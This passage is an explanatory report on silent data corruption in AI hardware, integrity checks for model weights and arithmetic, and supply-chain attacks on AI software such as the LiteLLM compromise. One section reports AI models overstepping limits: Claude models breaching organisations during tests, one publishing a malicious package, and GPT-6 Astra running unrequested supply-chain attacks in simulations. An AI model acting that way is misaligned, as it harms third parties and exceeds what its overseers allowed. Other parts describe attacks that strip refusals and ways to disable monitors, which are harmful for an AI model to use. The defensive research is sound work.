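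If either of the first two checks raises an alarm, the software throws away the gradients and repeats the step before updating the weights.

*TrainSDC* reports tests on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-0.6B, with 813 faults in 814 training steps. When each fault corrupted ten numbers, the unprotected Llama model's perplexity rose by about 4, while the protected model's perplexity hardly changed. With 100,000 corrupted numbers per fault, unprotected training broke down, but the protected model's perplexity rose by only 0.17. Protection slowed training by 1.65% for Llama and 6.76% for Qwen.

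In a separate test, the second check caught only 17 of 48 smaller faults in Llama and 7 of 48 in Qwen. Scaling the gradients provided most of the protection against the smaller faults. On its own, it reduced the rise in Llama's perplexity from about 4 to 0.07, but protecting against the larger faults required all three parts.

A bigger limitation is that the method assumes faults are transient. In the tests, repeated steps were always free of faults, but a GPU with a permanent defect could make the same mistake twice, and the two results would match. Permanent defects caused the incidents at ByteDance, but many of them appeared only intermittently, so repeating a calculation would probably expose some of them.

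### Is one flipped bit a realistic simulation?

Many fault simulations flip one random bit at a time. Tung and colleagues tested whether defective GPUs behave this way by simulating a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates. They fixed single points in the circuits at 0 or 1 and ran 63 small test programs, which took more than three million hours of simulator time. About 25,000 of the simulated faults caused silent corruption, producing about 600 million wrong values.

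| Type of wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero in place of the correct value | 50.7% |
| Another valid number | 48.3% |
| Infinity or NaN | 1.0% |

Fewer than 40% of the wrong values in the middle row differed from the correct value by a single bit. Errors affected the fraction more often than the exponent. They also tended to recur at regular intervals in memory, because a GPU handles data in groups that share circuits. A fault in the logic that schedules work often corrupted 20 to 75% of the output from one of the GPU's processing blocks.

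So flipping one random bit is a poor model of a defective GPU. It changes the exponent too often, which exaggerates the size of a typical error, but it affects far too few values. Altenbernd and colleagues' method shares this weakness, while *TrainSDC* flips four random bits in each of many scattered numbers. Tyagi and colleagues used error patterns from simulated hardware, but they gave single-bit flips more weight than multi-bit ones, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

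The results also suggest that checks for NaN and infinity will miss many faults. However, the checks may catch more than 1% of faults even if they flag only 1% of wrong values, since a single NaN can spread through a model and trigger an alarm.

The gate-level study covered only faults that hold a point permanently at 0 or 1, not the timing faults that come and go. The high share of zeros may also be partly because the test programs' output memory started out full of zeros. If a fault stopped a calculation on a real server, the memory might hold old data instead.

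Single-bit flips are still a reasonable model of some memory faults. Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a stored number in which exactly one bit had changed. The GPU's error correction should have repaired it but didn't, and they suspect the correction had failed. Zheng and colleagues, also at ByteDance, had ruled out memory as a source in the cases they studied.

### Testing machines before they join a job

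The simplest remedy is to find faulty servers before customers use them. The cloud provider that supplied Ma and colleagues tests the arithmetic units and communication links of each new server, then runs a short training job whose correct result it knows. It repeats the tests when a customer returns a server. But it can't test a server while a customer is using it, so a GPU that develops a fault during a training run of several months may go unnoticed.

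Tests also miss many faults that already exist. Standard hardware tools found 30% of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues confirmed as defective, and a popular stress test found 20%. When Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's tests on eight faulty machines, the tests detected two. Earlier work had reported that such tests catch about 70%, but these eight machines had already passed screening, which removed the cases that were easier to detect.

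Longer tests catch more faults but can still miss rare ones. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had first raised suspicion, some GPUs failed every time, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million replays. A GPU that passes tests after a reboot may also still be faulty. One GPU at ByteDance passed every test immediately after a reboot, but the same fault returned a month later.

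### Repeating work and going back to a checkpoint

Operators can also check calculations by repeating them. Doing everything twice doubles the computation, and Tung and colleagues note that correcting errors by majority vote triples it. Repeating only suspicious steps takes less computation. Altenbernd and colleagues look for potentially harmful changes to the weights and recompute the latest step when they find one. *TrainSDC* tested a version of this method and found that it slowed training by 11 to 12%. Checksums on matrix arithmetic can reduce the repeated work.

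If an error has affected the weights, the operator has to go back to a checkpoint saved before the error. This is difficult when the loss looked normal at the time, because later checkpoints may contain the damage too. Training will go wrong again unless the operator removes the faulty GPU.

Zheng and colleagues estimated how much computing both tasks would take with the usual method, which is to replay work in software until the error reappears. The table shows their estimates as a share of the computing needed for the whole training run. They describe the estimates as optimistic.

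| Share of steps with a visible error | Expected steps before an error | Repeating lost training | Finding the faulty GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.11% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.5% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1.5% | 290% |

For the rarest errors, finding one bad GPU would take almost three times as much computing as training the model. Repeating the lost training would take far less.

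### Finding and removing the faulty GPU

ByteDance's SDCHunter system looks for GPUs that compute wrong answers without warning. When a training job behaves strangely, the system returns to the latest checkpoint and divides the cluster into two halves, each with its own copies of the model. Both halves then train on the same data, and the system compares hashes of the numbers that pass between groups of layers. If the hashes differ, at least one half contains a faulty GPU, and the position of the first difference shows which group of machines to suspect. If it isn't clear which half is wrong, running a third copy on spare machines can identify it.

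The operator removes the whole suspect group and restarts training from the latest verified checkpoint. The system then replays the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, comparing their results layer by layer until it finds the GPU that first produced a different number.

This works only if healthy GPUs always give identical results, so ByteDance also fixes the order of calculations and communication during normal training. Zheng and colleagues report that the fixed order changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. The comparison adds less than 4% while it runs. Training can resume within an hour. Finding the individual faulty GPU takes up to another hour but does not delay the job.

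SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs by the time the paper was submitted. It caught all the confirmed cases in Zheng and colleagues' evaluation, but those cases exclude any defective GPU that nobody noticed. It caught 91% of artificial faults, whose total number the researchers knew. SDCHunter starts only after something looks wrong, so it can't detect corruption that leaves the loss normal and never causes a crash.

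Removing bad GPUs seems to reduce the problem. Lei and colleagues recorded 13 incidents in the first half of their monitoring period and 5 in the second, as operators removed the faulty GPUs from the cluster. The numbers are small, and GPUs that work correctly today can develop faults as they age, so operators have to keep checking them.

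## How can corruption be detected while a model is running?

Screening chips before a job starts can't catch later faults or an attacker who flips bits in a running server, so an operator also has to check the model while it runs. The operator can compare the weights in memory with a stored record, check the arithmetic, or test whether the model still behaves as it did before.

### Comparing the weights with a stored record

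The simplest method is to hash the weights right after loading them from a verified file, store the hash, and periodically rehash the copy in GPU memory to check that the hash is unchanged.

Suppose the operator does this every ten minutes. If a bit flips just after a check, the server uses the damaged weight for the next ten minutes. On average, the alarm comes five minutes after the flip. To ensure that no user receives an answer corrupted by the flip, the server would have to hold back every answer until the next check, which would make a chatbot unusable.

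Each check has to hash every weight, so checking more often takes more computation. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte language model, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. At that speed, a 140-gigabyte model (70 billion weights in BF16) would take about seven minutes.

Ordinary hashing is slow partly because each step needs the result of the one before. Sentry uses a Merkle tree instead. It cuts the weights into small blocks, hashes each block separately, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one remains. A GPU can process thousands of blocks at once, which made the fastest version 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. At 269 times the CPU's speed, hashing the 140-gigabyte model would take less than two seconds. Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry to check models as they load, but an operator could repeat the calculation later. At that speed, a check every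 ten minutes would use about 0.3% of the GPU's time, and a check every ten seconds would use about 16%.

Checks can also cover a model in pieces, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) does for models that don't fit in one GPU's memory. On a running server, an operator could hash one piece at a time between requests, but each piece would then go longer without a check.

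The reference hash needs protection too, since an attacker could replace it if it were stored in ordinary memory. A hash takes up only 32 bytes, so it can fit in the processor's own memory, which is much harder to reach. The operator could also sign the hash with a private key kept on another machine.

### RADAR, an early and cheaper check

Some researchers tried to save time by checking only the bits that attackers were likely to flip. In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) tested a bit-flip attack that Rakin had helped develop two years earlier. They ran it 100 times on each of two 8-bit image classifiers, with ten flips per run. All 1,000 flips in the first classifier and 913 of the 1,000 in the second hit the top bit of a weight.

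Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128. RADAR therefore adds up a group of weights, divides the sum by 128 and by 256, and rounds both results down. It then records whether each result is odd or even, which takes two bits per group.

For example, a group might contain the weights 5, −3, 12 and 7. Their sum is 21, so both results round down to 0, which is even. If the top bit of the 5 flips, the weight becomes −123 and the sum becomes −107. Both results now round down to −1, which is odd, so the check fails.

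An attacker could try to hide this by also flipping the top bit of the −3, which turns it into 125. The two changes cancel, so the sum is 21 again. To prevent this, RADAR uses a secret key to reverse the signs of some weights before adding them. If the key reverses the −3, the correct sum is 27 and the sum after both flips is −229. Dividing −229 by 256 and rounding down gives −1 instead of 0, so RADAR detects the change. RADAR also builds each group from weights that are spread out in memory, so an attacker can't easily tell which weights belong together.

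RADAR detected about 96% of bit flips in the larger classifier, ResNet-18. In a simulation, it slowed the model by 1.8%, compared with about 10% for a standard checksum. Its records for the whole model took up 5.6 kilobytes, small enough to keep on the chip.

RADAR is fast because it ignores most changes. A flip in a lower bit changes the sum by less than 128 and often leaves both records the same. Li and colleagues argued that attackers who avoided the top bit would need about three times as many flips. But *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes CoarseHammer, an attack that can use any flip in the parts of a model it targets. It doesn't need the bits that RADAR protects, so a check that covers all the data is safer.

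### Checking data that change

Checking the weights doesn't protect the intermediate results that a server saves and reuses when several prompts start with the same text. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) flipped single bits in these saved results for Qwen3-8B. In 13 of the 16 bit positions, a flip almost always left the answers fluent but changed 20% to 50% of them on average. The effect didn't fade over the next 100 requests.

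A server can detect corruption in saved results by hashing each block when it is complete and again before each reuse. If the hashes differ, the server discards the block and recalculates it. In tests, this caught all 120 bit flips, with no false alarms in 3,000 requests and no measurable loss of speed.

The speed test used a machine that handled one request at a time and whose CPU and GPU shared the same memory. On most servers, the check would take longer because the CPU would have to copy about 2.25 megabytes from the GPU for each block. A bit could also flip after the check but before the GPU reads the block. The developers of vLLM declined to add the check because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments.

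During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed record to check them against. But large training jobs keep several copies of the model, which should stay identical. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes hashing the copies regularly and comparing the results, which exposed a faulty machine and several software bugs. This method misses errors that change every copy in the same way. For example, if one chip calculates a wrong gradient and every copy applies it, the hashes still match.

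### Checking the arithmetic with sums

A faulty chip can also produce wrong answers from correct weights. Algorithm-based fault tolerance, which Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced in 1984, can find these errors without repeating the whole calculation.

Suppose a chip multiplies a grid of numbers with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by a grid with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct result has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The 50, for example, is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8.

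The columns of the result add up to 62 and 72. The chip can also calculate these sums without using the result. It adds up the columns of the first grid, which gives (4, 6), and multiplies this by the second grid:

- 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62
- 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

For the row sums, it adds up the rows of the second grid, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplies the first grid by these totals:

- 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41
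- 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

Now suppose the chip makes a mistake and produces 54 instead of 50.

| Sum | Calculated separately | Added up from the faulty result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 1 | 62 | 62 | 0 |
| Column 2 | 72 | 76 | 4 |
| Row 1 | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 93 | 97 | 4 |

The mismatches show that the error is in row 2, column 2, and that the number there is 4 too high. Subtracting 4 restores the 50.

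The method saves the most work on large grids. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 grids takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the separate sums need only about 34 million more. The slowdown is greater than the extra multiplications alone would cause, because the chip also has to add up the results and compare the sums.

The sums can also reveal a damaged weight, but only if they come from the original weights. Suppose the second grid holds the weights, and the 8 changes to 9 in memory. The result is now (19, 24) and (43, 54). If the software calculates the column sums from the damaged weights, the expected total for column 2 is 4 × 6 + 6 × 9 = 78, which matches 24 + 54. But if it stored the row totals 11 and 15 when the model was loaded, the expected total for row 2 is 93, and the actual total is 97.

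### Why small errors escape

Because of rounding, the two results for a sum rarely match exactly, even on a fault-free chip, so the software has to allow some difference before it raises an alarm. A wider tolerance causes fewer false alarms but lets more real errors through.

In *V-ABFT*, Gao, Hua and Chen (2026) calculate the tolerance from the average, highest and lowest values in the rows being multiplied. In one test, they multiplied BF16 grids of 1,024 by 1,024 random numbers between 0 and 1. With no fault, the two sums for a row differed by about 18. Their method allowed a difference of about 2,270, while an older method allowed 42,500. A typical number in the result is about 256, so even with the tighter tolerance, one number could rise to almost ten times its correct value without triggering an alarm.

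The test is unusually hard because all the numbers are positive, which makes the sums large. The table shows how often the method caught single flips in results when the inputs included both positive and negative numbers.

| Flipped exponent bit, counted from the top | Smaller grids (128 × 1,024 by 1,024 × 256) | Larger grids (both 4,096 × 4,096) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 100% | 100% |
| Fifth | 99.99% | 96.4% |
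| Sixth | 73.5% | 0% |

The check missed every flip in the sixth bit in the larger grids, even though such a flip makes a number 16 times larger or smaller. It produced no false alarms in 100,000 trials for each setting. Gao and colleagues estimate that checking results before the chip rounds them to a 16-bit format would make the method about 1,000 times more sensitive, but this requires changes to the low-level code. Their system slowed matrix multiplication on Ascend AI chips by 12% on average.

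*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method in four language models with about 7 to 8 billion weights. The researchers flipped between 1 and 256 bits at a time in a layer's results. Most flips didn't change the model's answer. The method caught most large errors but missed some smaller ones that changed the answer. Fewer flips changed the answer when the researchers stopped the model from saving and reusing intermediate results, so an error that passes the check once can go on affecting later words. The checks slowed models in the Qwen2.5 family by about 6% to 13%.

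These tests left out the multiplications inside attention because fast GPU code combines them with other steps. *FT-Transformer* (2025) protects attention by combining sums with limits on the size of certain values, which slowed the attention calculations by 13.9% on average.

### Checking that values stay within a range

Checking only whether a result is impossibly large takes less computation. Altenbernd and colleagues did this using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the result of multiplying a row by a column to at most the length of the row times the length of the column. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in the row or column.

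In the worked example, the row (3, 4) has length 5 and the column (6, 8) has length 10, so their product can't exceed 50. The faulty value of 54 breaks this limit. To save time, the practical version uses the longest row and the longest column to set one limit for the whole grid, which is also 50 here. It would miss a change from 19 to 23, which checking the row and column sums would detect.

This check caught 99% as many faults as the sums did in the four language models. It slowed generation by less than 5%, and by almost nothing in the larger models tested. But it was only 55% as effective on the router of a mixture-of-experts model. The router picks experts by comparing scores, so a small error can send a token to the wrong expert even when every score is within the limit.

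Range checks work best on large accidental errors. *TrainSDC* reports that its detector, which combines a range check with duplicated calculations, had an alarm rate in Llama of 43% for the smallest faults tested and 86% for the largest. An attacker can deliberately stay within the range, as Coalson and colleagues did by choosing bit flips that got past a limit on the size of the weights.

### Running a known test input

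Another option is to give the model a fixed input and check whether it still produces the same result. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) has the model generate one token from a fixed sequence of tokens. It compares the numbers from the last layer, before the software chooses the token, with a stored copy. This is much more sensitive than comparing the answer's words, because a fault can change the numbers without changing the word the model picks.

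In the strictest setting, LM-Fix runs this test after every answer and delivers the answer only if the test passes. The researchers flipped 500,000 random bits, one at a time, in each of ten models. The table shows results for four of them. The slowdown is the time the test takes relative to the time needed to generate an answer of up to 200 tokens.

| Model | Flips caught with 1 test token | With 200 test tokens | Slowdown with 200 | With 1,000 test tokens | Slowdown with 1,000 |
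|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (FP32) | 47.6% | 96.6% | 7.7% | 98.9% | 28.9% |
| Phi-4-mini (INT8) | 34.8% | 99.8% | 1.4% | 99.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (BF16) | 18.9% | 93.6% | 4.0% | 98.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama 2 13B (FP16) | 24.3% | 91.1% | 1.0% | 97.7% | 3.5% |

Longer tests probably work better because they pass more varied numbers through each weight, which gives a damaged weight more chances to change the result. With 200 tokens, the detection rate ranged from 91.1% to 99.8% across the ten models. Five models fell below 94%, although the abstract gives the rate as more than 94%.

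Most of the missed flips were in the least important bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. In a version of Llama with 3 billion weights, LM-Fix also caught every attempt by two attacks that remove refusals, including PrisonBreak. JITterFlip, a later attack on the running program, evaded LM-Fix.

The test compares numbers exactly, so a change in the order of additions could cause a false alarm. In a mixture-of-experts model, the test input passes through only some of the experts, so damage to the others could go unnoticed.

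Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that testing every few minutes may be enough, because GPUHammer needed about 30 hours per memory bank to find a useful bit flip. This argument is weaker now that GPUThor has made attacks on unprotected cards much faster, and an attacker can also do the slow search in advance.

### Can an attacker switch the checks off?

Most of these checks run as software on the machine they are meant to protect. An attacker with root access can stop the checker, change its reference values or make it report success. They can also restore the correct weights just before each check. Running checks at random times doesn't help much if the attacker can see a check start. With LM-Fix, an attacker who learned the test input could make the server return the stored numbers whenever that input appeared.

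Li and colleagues accepted this limit when they designed RADAR, assuming that the attacker couldn't change the core of the operating system or the memory inside the chip. Under that assumption, software checks are useful against faults and attackers who can only flip bits. They can't be relied on once an attacker controls the machine.

A stronger defence is to put the checker on hardware that the attacker doesn't control. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard circuit that sits on an AI chip, between the arithmetic units and the outside memory. Each small piece of the model carries a check value that depends on a secret key, which never leaves the chip. The guard tests every piece as it arrives and lets no result leave the chip until it has verified all the data used. Repeating the test at every read closes the gap between check and use.

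The check values replace some of the least important bits in 4-bit weights, which raised perplexity by less than 0.4% on average. In simulations with a small language model, reading the weights took 0.41% longer, compared with 1.95% for a design that stores its check values separately. Current GPUs would need new hardware to use the guard. The guard also assumes that the chip calculates correctly, so it wouldn't catch silent errors in the arithmetic. An attacker with root access could still change an answer after it left the chip.

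A company could instead use a second server to check the first. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a verification server, with its own hardware and software, that checks whether the model was likely to produce the answers the main server sent out. The check is meant to catch attackers who hide stolen weights in those answers, but it would also flag faults and bugs. If an attacker has root access to the main server, the second server has to get its copy of the answers from somewhere else, such as the network equipment. It also needs its own uncorrupted copy of the weights, which an outside user usually doesn't have.

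### Repairing the damage safely

Detecting corruption may not show which part of the model needs repair. *BitFlipScope* (2025) can trace damage to individual bits if it has a clean copy of the model for comparison. Without one, it can only identify the damaged block of layers.

A quick repair can leave a model less accurate than it was before the damage. When RADAR finds a damaged group of weights, it sets every weight in the group to zero. Ten bit flips had reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%. RADAR's repair brought it back to 66.3% with groups of 128 weights and 60.7% with groups of 512, although the paper's abstract gives a figure of more than 69%. Zeroing weights could be much more dangerous in a language model, since Yu and colleagues found that zeroing a single "super weight" can ruin one.

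Corrections based on sums can also go wrong. Gao and colleagues locate an error within a row with a second sum, in which each number is multiplied by its position. They divide the error in this sum by the error in the ordinary sum to find the position of the wrong number. Suppose the first and third numbers are both 4 too high. The ordinary sum is then 8 too high and the second sum is 16 too high, so the software wrongly identifies the second number as the error. It subtracts 8 from that number, and both sums then match even though three numbers are wrong. Defective GPUs often corrupt many numbers at once, so repeating the calculation on another chip is safer.

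LM-Fix is designed to restore the exact original weights. It compares each layer's output with a stored result to find the damaged layer, then narrows the search to particular rows and columns. It recovers the original values by solving equations. For example, if inputs of 2 and 3 originally gave an output of 23, and the second weight is 5, the first weight must be 4. The method can repair up to 50 weights per layer and needs extra memory equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's size. Tahmasivand and colleagues report that recovery is more than 100 times as fast as reloading the whole model, but they don't give the recovery time itself.

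After restoring the weights, the operator also has to discard any saved intermediate results and treat all answers since the last successful check as suspect, because the damaged model may have produced them. A faulty chip may cause errors again, and an attacker who still has access to the machine can flip the same bits again. If an attack seems possible, the operator should copy the damaged memory for investigation and move the model to another machine, because reloading it on the same one would erase the evidence and leave the model exposed to the attacker.

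## How does malicious code get loaded as a library, and would signatures stop it?

Checking a model's weights gives little protection if the software that reads them contains an attacker's code. Operators can install such code unknowingly as part of an ordinary package. In March 2026, criminals published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that passes requests from applications to AI models. LiteLLM's developers then began signing releases, but in October an attacker took over their release system and used it to sign and publish malware.

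### What happens when a program imports a package

Programmers write most AI software in Python and rely heavily on other people's packages. Python's standard installer, pip, usually downloads these from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish. It unpacks the files into a folder where Python looks for packages. Most packages need other packages, so pip fetches those too. An operator who asks for one package may end up with dozens, many from people they have never heard of.

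When a Python program imports a package, Python finds the package's main file and runs it from top to bottom. Normally this just defines functions for later use, but Python runs any instructions in the file, including ones that read a password file. If the package includes compiled code, the operating system loads that into the program's memory.

Operating systems generally give permissions to a whole program, based on which user started it, rather than to each package inside it. A package for formatting dates can therefore open the same files, read the same passwords and keys, and connect to the same networks as the code that runs the model.

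Python can run a package's code without an import. Each time it starts, it reads files ending in .pth from the package folder. These files mainly list other places to look for packages, but Python runs some of their lines as code. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* calls this a well-documented feature that attackers continue to use.

### A fake PyTorch package in 2022

An early attack on AI developers, in 2022, exploited the test version of the PyTorch library that its developers publish every night. That version depended on a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own site. Nobody had claimed that name on PyPI, so an attacker registered it there and uploaded a malicious package without needing a stolen password. When pip found the name in both places, it installed the copy from PyPI.

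PyTorch's developers warned anyone who had used pip to install the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December. The fake package collected information from the machine, including login keys and files from the user's home folder, and sent it to the attacker. It did this only if a program imported it, which PyTorch didn't do by default. The developers renamed their package and reserved the new name on PyPI.

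### How attackers reached LiteLLM

The attack on LiteLLM began with a break-in at another project, Trivy, a scanner from the company Aqua that checks software for security flaws. According to Akamai, a criminal group called TeamPCP exploited a badly configured workflow on GitHub, the site where Trivy's developers keep their code, and stole an access token, which works like a password for programs.

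Aqua disclosed a breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials. On 19 March, the group published a malicious version of Trivy and changed nearly all the version labels of its GitHub component to point to malicious code. Akamai counts 76 of 77 labels, while BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* counts 75 of 76.

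LiteLLM used Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes new versions. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes three weaknesses in that pipeline: it didn't require a specific version of Trivy, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, believe the malicious version of Trivy read those passwords during a scan.

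The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI on 24 March at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They left the source code on GitHub unchanged.

The first malicious version hid its malware in the file for LiteLLM's own server, so a program had to import that file to run it. The second also included a .pth file. Willison (2026) points out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing this version was enough to trigger the malware. It ran the next time anyone on the machine started Python from that installation, even for an unrelated task.

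The .pth file also led to the attack's discovery. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that a plugin in an engineer's code editor had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. When Python started, the .pth file launched a second copy of Python, which read the same file and launched another, and this continued until the machine crashed. This was a bug in the malware, and without it the attack might have gone unnoticed for longer.

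### What the malware did

The malware searched each machine for passwords, login keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's. If the machine belonged to a cluster managed with Kubernetes, a common system for running software on many servers, the malware tried to spread to every server in the cluster.

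It also installed a background program that contacted the attackers for further instructions. This program posed as a "System Telemetry Service", according to the official security advisory, which *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026) reproduces in full. Removing LiteLLM would therefore not have removed everything the attackers had installed.

The known harm was stolen credentials. No published account reports that the malware changed a model's weights or answers. In many cases the weights were not on the affected machine, because LiteLLM often connects to models that other companies run. But LiteLLM handles both the questions and the answers, so malicious code inside it could have altered them. The background program could also have downloaded code to do so later.

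### How many victims were there?

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads.

PyPI's figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes is more likely to be right than 40 minutes. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so there would have been only about 68,000 installations in 40 minutes, fewer than the 119,000 malicious downloads. In 2 hours and 32 minutes there would have been about 258,000. The malicious downloads are about 46% of that, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of installations automatically fetched the newest version.

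The number of downloads can exceed the number of victims, because one company's build pipeline may download the same package many times a day. In August, two security companies, Hudson Rock and CloudSEK, published better evidence from studies of the stolen data. Hudson Rock examined an archive of 433,909 files, with data from 2,488 business domains, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*.

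CloudSEK estimated that the attack had exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. The pipeline figure may actually count files, because it is close to the number of files in the archive, and only 118,829 of those were data dumps from build machines. CloudSEK also stressed that exposure did not prove that attackers had broken into an organisation, according to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* (2026).

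Some of these organisations may not have lost their data through LiteLLM. A third company, StepSecurity, counted 78,330 stolen secrets from 2,186 organisations, but Corgea (2026) notes that the count covers all of TeamPCP's attacks from 19 to 24 March, which began with the attack on Trivy.

Deleting the malicious package didn't cancel the stolen credentials. TechRadar's *Massive supply chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont found some still worked in August, even though the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them.

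### Packages published by AI agents

AI agents have also started to carry out such attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with some of its safeguards off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for.

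### Model files that run code

An attacker can also put code in a model file. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data, can store almost any object a program uses because a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects. Some of these instructions make Python fetch a named function and call it.

Python follows the instructions in a pickle file as it loads the file. Those instructions might call a function that arranges numbers into a grid of weights, but an attacker can make them call one that runs commands on the machine. The commands can run before the model is used, with all the permissions of the program that opened the file. Python's documentation warns users to load pickle data only from sources they trust.

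PyTorch has a restricted mode for loading pickle files that allows only a short list of functions. Its developers made this mode the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. A few months later they disclosed a flaw in earlier versions that let a malicious file run code even when the user had turned the mode on.

Safetensors files avoid this problem because they hold no instructions to run. In 2023, the security company Trail of Bits audited the software that reads these files and found no critical flaw that let a file run code.

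Some models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, come with their own Python code as well as a weight file. The loading software runs this code if the user allows it, and the code gets the same permissions as any other package, whatever format the weights are in.

### What scanners have missed

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malicious pickles. One of its tools, Picklescan, reads a file's instructions without running them and looks for calls to dangerous functions. This catches simple attacks, but Python and its packages contain too many functions for anyone to list every one that an attacker might misuse.

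A scanner may also read a file differently from the program that loads it. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that Picklescan hadn't flagged. The attacker had put the malicious instructions at the start of a pickle that was broken further on. Python follows pickle instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones before reaching the broken part. Picklescan was built to read complete files, so it reported an error instead of a threat. Hugging Face removed the models, and Picklescan's developers changed how it handles broken files.

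Later that year, another security company, JFrog, found three more ways to get a malicious model past Picklescan. One used an archive with an error that stopped the scanner but not PyTorch. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a pickle file is safe. Operators are safer using safetensors where they can, and opening any pickle they need on a machine with no valuable data or credentials.

### Fixing versions in advance

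The simplest defence against a malicious update is not to install it. A lock file lists the exact version of every package a program needs, with a hash of each file, and the installer rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. An operator who had locked LiteLLM to version 1.82.6 before the March attack would have kept getting that version throughout.

LiteLLM's official Docker image, a bundle containing the program and everything it needs to run, also used fixed package versions. LiteLLM says this kept customers who ran the image safe in March.

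A version label alone can offer much less protection than a hash. When TeamPCP pointed the version labels of Trivy's GitHub component to malicious code, pipelines set to use a specific old version got that code instead. PyPI therefore advises developers to identify code on GitHub by its hash, which the attackers couldn't have redirected to different code.

A lock file doesn't guarantee that the original version was safe. If an operator had updated LiteLLM during the attack, the new lock file would have contained the malware's hash, and the malware would have passed every later check against that file.

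PyPI also recommends a cooldown, which tells the installer to ignore any version less than, say, three days old. This would have blocked both malicious versions of LiteLLM, because PyPI removed them within hours. The fake torchtriton was available for about five days, so a three-day wait would only have delayed it.

Waiting also delays security fixes, so some update tools skip the cooldown for them. If everyone waited, fewer people would run a new version early enough to notice a problem. FutureSearch found the March malware because an engineer's machine had installed it almost immediately. Detection would depend more, if everyone waited, on researchers who scan new packages without running them on important machines.

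### A malicious release with a genuine signature

A signature might have helped in March, when attackers uploaded malicious LiteLLM packages. They couldn't have signed the packages if LiteLLM had kept a signing key out of their reach. But LiteLLM stored its publishing passwords in the environment where Trivy ran, and the attackers could have stolen a signing key stored there too. Users would also have had to check signatures and reject unsigned packages.

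After the attack, LiteLLM put the stages of its pipeline in separate environments and began signing its Docker images. It also adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that gives an approved build workflow a short-lived credential, so developers don't have to store a permanent one. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* also reports that only an account tied to a particular laptop in the office could publish a release.

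On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026). The next day, the company suspected a recently patched software flaw. But *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traced the attack to a key that LiteLLM had published by mistake five months earlier.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises that investigation:

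- On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM put a file containing the master key to an experimental system in a public GitHub repository. The team noticed the mistake but never cancelled the key.
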